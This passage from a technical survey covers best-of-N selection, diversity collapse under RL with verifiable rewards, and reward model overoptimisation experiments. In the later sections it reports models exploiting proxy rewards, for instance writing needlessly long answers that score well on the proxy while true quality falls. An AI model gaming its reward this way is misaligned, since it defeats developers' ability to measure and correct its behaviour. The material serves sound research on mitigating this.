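N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M(π* ‖ π_ref), with M = N / log(1/ε_pw).

The second term is the part of π*'s probability left over after capping each response's probability at M times its reference probability. This coverage term shrinks as N grows, while the error term grows, as in the earlier bound on expected reward.

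They also prove that no method of choosing among reference samples can guarantee a substantially smaller shortfall. For every method, there is a problem where the shortfall is at least on the order of the smallest possible value of M · ε_pw + E_M(π* ‖ π_ref). Best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches this up to a logarithmic factor. But the guarantee is of little use with a mediocre reward model. If the model misorders one pair in ten, then, ignoring constants, the first term passes 1, the largest possible shortfall in win rate, at N = 5.

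Best-of-N can do badly at large N even when the reward model misorders few pairs. For example, a reward model that gives its top score to the worst 0.1% of responses and ranks the rest correctly misorders only about 0.2% of pairs. Best-of-N with this model has a win rate of 94% at N = 31, 90% at N = 100 and 37% at N = 1,000, the last of which is worse than a single unselected sample.

Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw N responses and return a random one from the top N/M. Its bound is M · ε_pw + E_M(π* ‖ π_ref) + 1/N, again up to a constant, so more samples do not weaken the guarantee. In the same example with M = 31, the win rate settles at about 95% as N grows. The method is safe because it does not take the maximum. With M = 1,000 and a very large N, it would return almost only the overrated responses.

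### What is being scored

Huang, Block and colleagues found that best-of-N cannot reach the best possible guarantee on expected reward, but that a chi-squared penalty can. Sriraman and Block's later result does not contradict this, because it concerns win rate. They show that the chi-squared method's regret can then be any number of times larger than that of their top-fraction method, even with the best setting of each.

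Sriraman and Block argue for win rate because raters supply comparisons and never a numerical reward. Multiplying a reward model's scores by ten changes its squared error but doesn't change which response best-of-N chooses. However, win rate uses only the order of responses, so it ignores how much better or worse one is than another. A model that gives a slightly better answer 99 times in 100 and a dangerous one the other time has a win rate of 99%. Sriraman and Block themselves prove that, if rewards have no upper limit, the loss in expected reward can be arbitrarily large even when the pairwise error is close to zero.

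With 0/1 rewards, win rate and average reward no longer conflict. If the model is correct with probability μ and the reference model with probability p, the win rate is 1/2 + (μ − p)/2, so the two measures rise together. Tuned best-of-N is then optimal for both, so the case for hard selection is strongest on automatically checked tasks when only one answer counts.

In the forum exchange, one of the essay's authors concluded that the disagreement was mostly about a similar choice, whether a language model should be a decision-maker or a model of a probability distribution over texts. A commenter gave an example of each. Someone who wants the shortest path through a maze gains nothing from a spread over several short paths, while someone who wants to know about tomorrow's weather needs probabilities. Temperature-zero regret suits the maze but not the forecast, because a forecaster who predicts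 rain whenever it is more likely than not has zero regret whether the chance of rain is 51% or 99%.

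## Experiments: variety of answers when the penalty is weakened, removed or replaced

Researchers measure the variety of a model's answers in several ways, and the same training run can raise some measures and lower others. Entropy reflects the spread of everything the model writes, right or wrong. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Other researchers count the distinct correct answers among k samples, or measure how evenly the model spreads its probability over different kinds of correct answer.

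*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It measures how evenly correct responses are spread across different kinds using pairwise diversity, 1 − Σ q_c², where q_c is the share of correct responses that are of kind c. This is the chance that two randomly drawn correct responses differ in kind. It is 0 if all correct responses are of the same kind and 1 − 1/m if they divide evenly among m kinds.

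The table shows an invented model before and after training, on a problem with four kinds of correct answer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Shares of the four kinds among correct answers | 25% each | 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% |
| Pass@8 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Distinct correct answers in 8 samples | 0.73 | 1.21 |
| Pairwise diversity | 0.75 | 0.06 |

After training, this model nearly always gives the same correct answer. Pass@8 and the number of distinct answers still rise, because a model that is right more often has more chances to produce its rarer answers.

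Entropy can mislead in the opposite direction. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the entropy of a model with accuracy ρ into three parts:

H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ · H(correct responses) + (1 − ρ) · H(wrong responses),

where h(ρ), the entropy of being right or wrong, is at most log 2. In their training runs, wrong responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Suppose the two entropies are 150 and 50, and accuracy rises from 30% to 80%. Total entropy then falls from about 121 to 71, even if the correct responses are exactly as varied as before.

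Concern about lost variety is older than verifiable rewards. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* cites Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) for the observation that RLHF reduces output diversity. With open-ended text, researchers have to decide whether two answers really differ, either by comparing wording or by asking another model to judge. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this problem with ModeBench, a set of five kinds of task in which a program checks both whether an answer is right and which kind of solution it is. Different kinds of solution have different final answers in tasks such as graph colouring or choosing ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits, while in the algebra task they reach the same answer by different steps.

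### Weaker and stronger penalties

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to write routes through a random network of 100 points. The model first learned to imitate ten random routes for each training pair of start and end points. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 otherwise.

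Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. The number of distinct correct routes in 100 samples kept falling after that, until the model wrote only one route per pair. Its accuracy on new pairs also fell late in training. With a penalty, the model kept many routes but its training accuracy stayed below 100%, and a larger β gave more variety and less accuracy.

Variety keeps falling at full accuracy, which fits the theory for β = 0, where nothing in the objective preserves variety. Wang and colleagues prove that once their model stops making mistakes, its expected distance from an even spread over the valid next steps cannot shrink.

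D'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on each of ModeBench's five tasks with three unpenalised algorithms. Pairwise diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python task, the model could solve 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards. The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B lost 98–99% of the solutions it had found beyond the first for each problem, while the two larger models lost 42–72%.

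They then added a KL penalty to the 0.5B model's training, with β set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The table compares the largest penalty with no penalty and with replay, their own method. Replay stores one correct response of each kind that the model discovers and keeps training on all of them equally. The unpenalised pass@8 figures average only two runs.

| | Snack planning: pass@8 | Snack planning: pairwise diversity | Algebra: pass@8 | Algebra: pairwise diversity |
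|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.531 | 0.000 | 0.460 | 0.000 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.825 | 0.931 | 0.207 | 0.099 |
| Replay | 0.797 | 0.557 | 0.816 | 0.039 |

In snack planning, the penalty improved both success and variety. In algebra it more than halved the success rate and saved little variety.

Theory explains part of this contrast. With 0/1 rewards, the optimum at β = 0.3 multiplies the reference model's odds of being right by e^(1/0.3), or about 28. This raises a model that is right 10% of the time to 76%, but one that is right 0.1% of the time to only 2.7%. If all the algebra problems were equally hard, a pass@8 of 0.207 would mean that 2.9% of single attempts succeed, which is the success rate at the optimum for a reference model that is right about 0.1% of the time. This is only a rough check, because real problems differ in difficulty and training may have stopped short of the optimum.

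The variety results agree with theory at large β but not at small β. The optimum keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers at every β, so pairwise diversity in snack planning should have stayed near its starting value of 0.91, as it did at β = 0.3. But averaged over the three tasks where d'Aliberti and colleagues could measure the starting diversity, variety fell as β fell, and it almost disappeared without a penalty. The optimum hardly changes over the lower part of this range, because at β = 0.1 it already multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 22,000. The loss of variety at small β must therefore come from the training process, as the theory of self-reinforcing answers suggests.

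Wang and colleagues draw a more general conclusion about when a penalty helps. In their model, training with a penalty settles where each next step has either zero probability or a probability proportional to

π_ref(step) · exp(p/β),

where p is the chance that the step leads to a valid route. As in the tilted distribution, valid steps that start rare stay rare relative to equally good common ones. They argue that a penalty preserves useful variety when the reference model is already capable, and holds training back when it is weak. They suggest that this explains why earlier studies disagreed about the penalty. Their experiments did not vary the strength of the reference model, so the conclusion rests on the theorem, although the contrast between snack planning and algebra is consistent with it.

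### Entropy collapse

A much smaller penalty can also affect training. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, to turn questions into database queries. One run had no penalty, and another used β = 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that.

Without the penalty, entropy collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 in that run. In the run with the schedule, it fell to 0.20, and the model kept improving past step 100. The scheduled run ended 2.09 percentage points more accurate under greedy decoding and 1.96 points more when 16 sampled queries voted on the answer. The greedy decoding difference is about 32 of the 1,534 test questions, and some of it could be chance because there was only one run of each kind.

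Rising accuracy is unlikely to explain the fall in entropy. Even in the better run, test accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 68.5%. If wrong queries accounted for all of the entropy, that change would reduce it by about a tenth, but entropy fell by three quarters in the unpenalised run. The queries must have become more uniform, though we cannot tell from total entropy whether this happened among the right queries or the wrong ones.

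The optimum does not explain the difference between the runs. A query that returns the right result earns 2.0 points of reward, so at β = 0.005 the optimum favours it by a factor of e^400, which is in effect the zero-temperature limit. The penalty probably helped by slowing the model's drift while it was still exploring. Kakkar and colleagues also trained the 31-billion-parameter version of the model, whose entropy started at only 0.17 and fell to between 0.02 and 0.08. They suggest that the low starting entropy partly explains why the larger model gained less from reinforcement learning.

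Huang, Yan and colleagues show that sampling noise can reduce entropy even when the rewards favor no response. They gave every response a reward of 1, which made the expected update zero. They prove that, under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, entropy still falls on average because the model keeps training on its own random samples. They also tried a reward of −1 for every response, which pushes the model away from the responses it has just sampled. Most of those updates should increase entropy, but they still observed the occasional sharp falls that their analysis predicts.

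If noise partly causes the fall in entropy, less noisy updates should slow it. In the reinforcement-learning runs, methods that reduce noise by comparing each reward with a baseline did slow the fall, and they ended with similar training reward. The outcome at a given β therefore depends on how the algorithm estimates the gradient as well as on the objective.

### The dispute over pass@k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started a dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches models to reason or only makes them more consistent. According to Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, their trained models did better than the base models on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when both were given many. The pattern appeared across algorithms, model families and kinds of task. Yue and colleagues took it as evidence that training with verifiable rewards does not extend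 a model's reasoning ability beyond its base model's.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* reproduces the decline but disputes the conclusion. Its experiments train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs, with β = 0 and eight samples per problem. The table gives pass@256 on four test sets. REINFORCE is the basic algorithm, and Bayesian Boundary Gating is the paper's remedy, which concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves.

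| | Base model | REINFORCE | Bayesian Boundary Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

All of the trained models had a higher pass@1 than the base model. The remedy's gain was slightly smaller than GRPO's, with a pass@1 of 37.1% on OlympiadBench compared with 39.6% for GRPO. The remedy also weighted correct answers less than wrong ones, which preserves some pass@256 on its own, so the gating does not account for the whole effect.

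The paper attributes the decline to overtraining on problems that the model can already solve. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. In another test, training only on problems with no correct answer among the eight samples raised pass@256 above the base model's on two harder benchmarks, while training only on problems with higher success rates lowered it.

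These results show that the average can fall despite real gains. They do not show whether the gains are new abilities. A problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts will go unsolved in 77% of tests with 256 attempts, so training may only have made a rare solution common.

The timing also makes it harder to blame overtraining for the whole loss. Averaged over OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between epochs 5 and 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. But the base model's pass@256 was 79.7%, so about half of the total loss happened during the first five epochs, which also produced most of training's benefit.

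Pass@k does not directly measure variety among correct answers. A model that gives the same correct answer every time has a pass@k of 100% for every k. Average pass@k can fall only if the model becomes less likely to solve some problems. For example, suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 100% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 50%, while average pass@256 falls from 99.7% to 50%.

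Zhou attributes this pattern to small samples. On a problem that the model rarely solves, most groups of eight responses contain no correct answer, so GRPO learns nothing from them. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the shared weights, and the rare solution may disappear before training reinforces it. Zhou points out that the optimum of the penalised objective cannot produce this pattern on the training problems, because at every β it raises the success rate on any problem that the reference model sometimes solves.

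Zhou tested this account by training Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-level problems. The results below come from single runs, apart from the fixed base model.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, β = 0.035 | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 22.9% | 70.8% |
| GRPO, no penalty, stopped at step 300 of 1,000 | 25.0% | 70.2% |
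| Penalty only where the base model failed | 28.8% | 73.2% |

The ordinary penalty recovered about two points of pass@256 but lowered pass@1 by about one point. Stopping training early did just as well on pass@256 without lowering pass@1.

In the last row, Zhou drew eight responses to each problem from the base model. If none was correct, training on that problem only kept the model close to the base model. Otherwise, it used unpenalised GRPO. Over three seeds, this method beat plain GRPO by about 4 points on pass@1 and 4.7 on pass@256, with little variation between seeds.

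Zhou also found that plain GRPO's losses were concentrated on problems that the base model solved between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. The counts behind this finding are hard to reconcile, because Zhou reports an average of 654 such problems lost in each run but only 201 lost across all difficulty levels. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size.

Bayesian Boundary Gating trains most heavily on problems with no observed success, while Zhou's method stops reward training on them. Both may work because they limit how much training on easier problems hurts the model's performance on rarely solved ones. The first reduces the number of updates from easier problems, and the second keeps the model's behavior on the hard ones from changing.

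Results on ordinary mathematics tests fit this explanation. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that unpenalised training lowered pass@32 from 87.5% to 76.7%, and that adding replay brought it back to 85.0%. The checker graded only final answers, so replay could store just one solution per problem and could not balance different methods. Replay seems to have helped by keeping the model from forgetting how to solve problems it had solved before. MaxRL, a training objective that gives successes more weight when they are rare, also reached 85.0% without replay, though in a single run.

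Reinforcement learning does not always lower pass@k. For the larger database-query model, Kakkar and colleagues found that it raised greedy accuracy from 71.2% to 73.7% and barely changed pass@16, which went from 76.9% to 77.2%. Supervised training on verified solutions to questions the model had always failed raised pass@16 to 81.3%, and reinforcement learning afterwards preserved the gain. Sixteen attempts may be too few, though, to reveal a loss that appears at 256.

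### Training towards a different distribution

If unpenalised training loses variety because its objective rewards all correct answers equally, adding a preference among them should help. Lochab and colleagues tested this with uniform-correct policy optimisation (UCPO), which favours an even spread over correct answers. UCPO keeps the total credit that GRPO gives to the correct responses in a group, but moves some of it from common responses to rare ones. For two correct responses with relative probabilities of 90% and 10%, redistributing a fifth of the credit lowers the common response's share from 50% to 42% and raises the rare one's from 50% to 58%.

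They trained three models on 10,000 mathematics problems with β = 0 throughout. The table shows averages over five sets of test problems.

| | GRPO pass@1 | UCPO pass@1 | GRPO pass@64 | UCPO pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

UCPO improved pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points, and only the smallest model lost much accuracy on a single attempt. But it beat the best rival method by less than one point in each case. The largest gain on a single benchmark, 13 points for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, came from solving four more of the 30 problems.

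Lochab and colleagues also measured variety among correct solutions as the share of a solution's equations that do not appear in the other correct solutions. UCPO raised this share from 0.182 to 0.215. An ordinary entropy bonus lowered it to 0.154, although the bonus slightly improved average pass@64 for all three models. General randomness is therefore a poor substitute for a preference among correct answers, as one would expect if much of the added entropy goes to wrong ones.

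UCPO did much worse when d'Aliberti and colleagues tried it on ModeBench with Qwen2.5-0.5B. They compared several methods with unpenalised training over five seeds. UCPO's average gain in pairwise diversity was at most 0.02. GAPO, which gives more credit to kinds of answer that are rare within a group, gained 0.225. Its approach is similar to inverse probability scaling, which Sinha and colleagues propose as a remedy for self-reinforcement. SetPO, which rewards each response for what it adds to the variety of its group, gained 0.066. Replay combined with MaxRL gained 0.320.

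This result does not refute the earlier one. The ModeBench model was much smaller, d'Aliberti and colleagues did not tune the rival methods for their tasks, and they counted kinds of solution, whereas Lochab and colleagues compared equations. But a method that only adjusts credit among fresh samples cannot help a kind of answer that is missing from the group.

Replay addresses this weakness directly. Averaged over the five tasks, pairwise diversity was 0.004 without replay, 0.133 when past successes were replayed in proportion to how often they occurred, and 0.372 when every kind was replayed equally. The two replay versions also differed in how strongly they weighted replay. A cleaner comparison changed only the balance between stored answers, and equal weights gave 0.32 more kinds of correct answer per problem in eight samples, with no detectable loss of accuracy. Both results support the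 theory that common answers crowd out rare ones because they receive more reinforcement.

Replay also raised average pass@8 by 0.34 for the 0.5B model, so greater variety did not mean less success. Replay sometimes preserved success without much variety. In a single run of the 7B model on algebra, pass@8 under unpenalised MaxRL rose from 0.227 to 0.365 and then fell to zero, with none of 4,096 final responses correct. With replay, pass@8 reached 0.744, but pairwise diversity was only 0.017. In snack planning, where the 7B model already succeeded often, replay made almost no difference.

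Huang, Yan and colleagues kept a penalty but changed what it measures. Their conditional KL penalty compares only the correct responses of the trained model with those of the reference model:

E[r(y)] − β · KL( π(correct responses) ‖ π_ref(correct responses) ).

Moving probability from wrong answers to right ones does not increase this penalty, as long as the right answers keep their relative proportions. With 0/1 rewards, the best model is therefore the filtered model at every positive β, and a developer need not make β small to allow full accuracy. In practice, the algorithm penalises a correct response when its log-probability ratio to the reference model exceeds the average among the correct responses in its group.

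The two penalties were compared by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems with GRPO. A strong ordinary penalty severely limited the gain in reward. The conditional penalty at β = 1 preserved the distribution of correct answers about as well as the ordinary one at β = 0.3, with higher accuracy throughout. After 20 epochs, the unpenalised model did best on problems like those in its training data but collapsed on a much harder set, while the conditional penalty did better than the ordinary one across the tests. Some accuracy was still lost because responses share network weights. The method also needs at least two correct responses in a group, so it can't preserve a solution that the model almost never samples.

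Wang and colleagues obtained varied answers without a penalty by replacing the policy gradient with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns a value for each possible next step. They rewarded the model for reaching the destination and penalised every move between unconnected points. In theory, all valid steps then converge to the same value, so the method favours none of them. In their route-planning experiments, Q-learning preserved variety and was significantly more accurate than the policy gradient on new pairs of start and destination. However, it failed almost completely when they rewarded only complete valid routes, so the method depends on being able to check individual steps.

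d'Aliberti and colleagues tested whether the extra answers are useful, which none of these measures shows. They took eight answers from each model and then changed the task, for example by removing an ingredient or a colour. In all five kinds of task, the models trained with replay were more likely to have an answer that still worked.

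## Experiments: how far an imperfect reward can be pushed

To observe overoptimisation, researchers have to measure the true reward, which for most tasks would mean asking people to judge every output. They use two substitutes to avoid this. For open-ended text, they use a large "gold" reward model instead of human raters to label pairs of responses, and train smaller proxy models on those labels. They then maximise a proxy's score and track the gold score. For mathematics and similar tasks, they select responses with an ordinary reward model and check the final answers against an answer key.

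### The founding study

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, once with best-of-N and once with PPO at β = 0.

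With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gain R in gold score:

best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions then remained accurate up to N = 60,000.

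The two formulas imply very different margins for error. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and loses its whole gain at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Because the divergence grows with log N, a gold score that peaks at N = 100 would return to its starting level only at about N = 5 million. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at 2.7 times the peak distance. Without a penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run about 2.7 times as long as the ideal one would lose its whole gain. Both estimates assume that the fits hold at those distances.

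The negative term in the best-of-N formula is b times the divergence, so the damage grew with log N, much more slowly than the √N in the worst-case bound of Huang, Block and colleagues.

Larger proxies could be optimised further. In reinforcement learning, a hardly changed with the proxy's size, while b shrank steadily. If a/b is 3, for example, cutting b by a quarter moves the peak 2.7 times as far out and doubles its height. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher score and so gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

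Normally distributed noise that is independent of the true reward can't explain the fall in gold score, because it only slows the rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. In other experiments, they had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

### What the KL penalty achieved

Gao and colleagues also ran PPO with several values of β. At a given KL distance, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised run, but their gold scores were not measurably higher. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much as early stopping would have.

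This fits the theory, which shows that the tilted distribution has the highest proxy reward of any model at its distance from the reference model, but not that it has the highest true reward at that distance. The insurance argument covers only worst-case errors within a budget, and a real proxy's errors may be quite different. In these runs the penalty mattered because it limited how far the model moved, which is still useful to a developer who has no gold score to show when to stop.

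Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings, so it may not be general. They also could not explain why PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit KL penalty.

### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as DPO that train directly on comparisons. With GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, the formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. The best-of-N formula, a quadratic in d, fit about as well as the reinforcement-learning one. The rise and fall therefore carried over to these methods, but the data could not distinguish the two formulas.

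Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that no method can gain more than

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

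where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model cannot raise this limit, because the comparisons contain too little information about which responses are better. More data therefore justifies a lower temperature, but only slowly.

To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded its peak gold score over N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M. The results were similar when they reweighted the same samples by exp(r/β) and tuned β, which approximates the tilted distribution.

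A straight line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation in the smallest proxy's results, so those results hardly favour either log M or √(log M), although the larger proxies favoured √(log M). The choice matters for extrapolation, because repeating the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons under √(log M) and 150 million under log M. Part of the improvement may come from more varied prompts, since the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. Aouad and colleagues did not train a language model against the proxies, so their results do not retest the finding about the KL penalty.

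Another experiment shows why a high proxy score is poor evidence of quality. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) used three reward models to select responses from a small Gemma model, each picking its highest-scoring response from up to 405 samples. The standard Bradley–Terry model's selections had the highest normalised proxy scores of the three but the lowest scores from the gold model.

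### Best-of-N against an answer key

Huang, Block and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers to each question in several test sets and drew samples of 8,192 from them. The table shows how much selection changed accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, as a percentage of the model's accuracy without selection. OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, was the smallest of their four reward models, and ARMO-RM was the largest. The remedy is InferenceTimePessimism, their selection method based on the chi-squared penalty.

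| | OASST: best-of-N | OASST: remedy | ARMO-RM: best-of-N | ARMO-RM: remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

Picking the answer that OASST scored highest out of 8,192 was worse than taking one at random. Picking the answer that ARMO-RM scored highest improved all four models and did at least as well as the remedy, though only Mistral-7B's lead was clearly larger than the margin of error. On the harder MATH problems, best-of-N with Mistral-7B ranged from a loss of 20% with OASST to a gain of 133% with a third reward model.

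The comparison also favours the remedy, because Huang, Block and colleagues tuned the remedy's β but fixed N at 8,192. They report that best-of-N performs about as well as the remedy when N is well chosen, as their theory predicts for right-or-wrong rewards.

### Tuning N or softening the choice

Khalaf and colleagues trained very small proxies of 44 million parameters on data labeled by a gold model, which was itself trained on human preferences. In half the settings, they added 25% label noise to imitate disagreement between raters. Each proxy then ranked 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

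Where the gold score rose and then fell, best-of-N could be tuned to the N at the peak. Soft best-of-N with a well-chosen β also reached the peak, and avoided the decline at larger N. Unlike tuned best-of-N, it therefore didn't depend on choosing the right N, though it still needed the right β. In some runs the proxy disagreed with the gold model from the start, and the best setting was to ignore the proxy. The paper notes that an ordinary search over settings can also find a good one when the true scores that HedgeTune needs are unavailable.

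The experiments also included Best-of-Poisson, a version of best-of-N in which N is one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its output distribution is almost identical to the tilted distribution, and at equal proxy reward their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007. Best-of-Poisson still overoptimised when the average N was too large, as the tilted distribution can when β is too low.

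A simpler test used a true reward equal to the proxy except in the top 5% of scores, where the true reward fell as the proxy rose. From about N = 50, tuned soft best-of-N had a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. At N = 50, 92% of sets of 50 responses contain at least one from that top 5%.

### Changing the score

Regularised best-of-N keeps the hard maximum but subtracts a penalty from each candidate's reward. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) compares several versions. One uses a KL penalty, which for a single chosen response is −β · log π_ref(y), so it penalises responses with low probability under the reference model. Another penalises responses that differ in meaning from the other candidates. Both can improve on plain best-of-N, but a simpler penalty based only on length did as well or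 better. Much of the benefit may therefore not require measuring closeness to the reference model.

Ichihara and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues as evidence that best-of-N needs such protection. With 25% label noise, roughly the level of disagreement between real raters, performance fell once N exceeded 16. This threshold is specific to that set-up. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed a third of their labels, the peak gold score still grew with more data. Their noise followed the Bradley–Terry model, so it mostly affected pairs of similar quality, where a wrong label does less harm.

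Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unusual responses. They train a second network on ordinary responses to predict the reward model's internal features. Its prediction error tends to be larger on unusual responses, so their method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward. They tested it on answers from Llama-3.2-3B, with OASST as the reward model. The table gives accuracy at the best N and at N = 512. "Caution alone" ignores the reward and picks the response with the smallest prediction error.

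| | Best-of-N: best N | Best-of-N: N = 512 | With caution: best N | With caution: N = 512 | Caution alone: N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, combining caution with OASST's scores beat plain best-of-N by 3.3 points, even when plain best-of-N used its best N. But caution alone did nearly as well on GSM8K and better on the other two sets, so the scores added little on GSM8K and did harm on the others. The reward model's internal features were more useful than its scores. When Yu and colleagues trained the second network to predict a random network's features instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

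The second network was trained only on GSM8K prompts, so its benefit on the other sets suggests that it generalises. But accuracy on those sets was below 23% throughout, and the methods might rank differently where the model performs well. The trial also does not show how much caution would help with a stronger reward model.

### How common the failure is

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for overoptimisation across 13 reward models and five kinds of task, including mathematics, science questions and programming. They used public sets of 32 responses per prompt, with the correctness of each response already known. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top eighth of responses by proxy score were at least as accurate as the responses overall. All six exceptions involved MBPP+, a test of Python programming.

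Of the six reward models, only Eurus-RM-7B clearly showed the familiar rise and fall in accuracy, which peaked at N = 2 and then dropped by 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. With three others, any selection lowered accuracy. One of these was Nemotron-340B, which lowered it by 7.6 points, so a very large reward model can fail too.

Gui and colleagues then used half of the data to set a cap on N and the other half to test it. Across the six failing combinations, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with N = 32, the same gain as soft best-of-N. For predicting where a cap would help, an ordinary measure of how well the reward model ranks pairs of responses worked about as well as their own measure, which uses only the top scores.

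The researchers also generated 256 answers per problem with Qwen2.5-7B and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models received both question and answer, accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 showed no statistically supported decline up to N = 256. When one reward model received only the answers, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6 points. The missing question was probably not the whole cause, because accuracy did not clearly decline when the researchers hid the question but kept the usual chat format.

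These results are more reassuring than those with OASST, but they cover smaller searches, which can miss failures that appear in larger ones. In the earlier example of a reward model that overrates one response in 1,000, best-of-32 would return an overrated response only about 3% of the time. Similarly, in Gui and colleagues' simulations with mildly heavy-tailed errors, the true reward was still rising at N = 512, although theory guarantees that it eventually falls.

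### Randomness without a reference model

An entropy bonus also keeps a model from settling on one answer, and it needs no reference model. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether it prevents overoptimisation. They trained models of 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise online posts, and a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, compared their summaries with reference summaries.

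At a learning rate that works well with a KL penalty, the 1-billion-parameter model overoptimised at every entropy bonus tested. At a tenth of that rate, the stable runs won 50–55% of comparisons, up from 30–35% before reinforcement learning. But a run with no bonus won about 50%, so the lower learning rate probably accounts for most of the gain.

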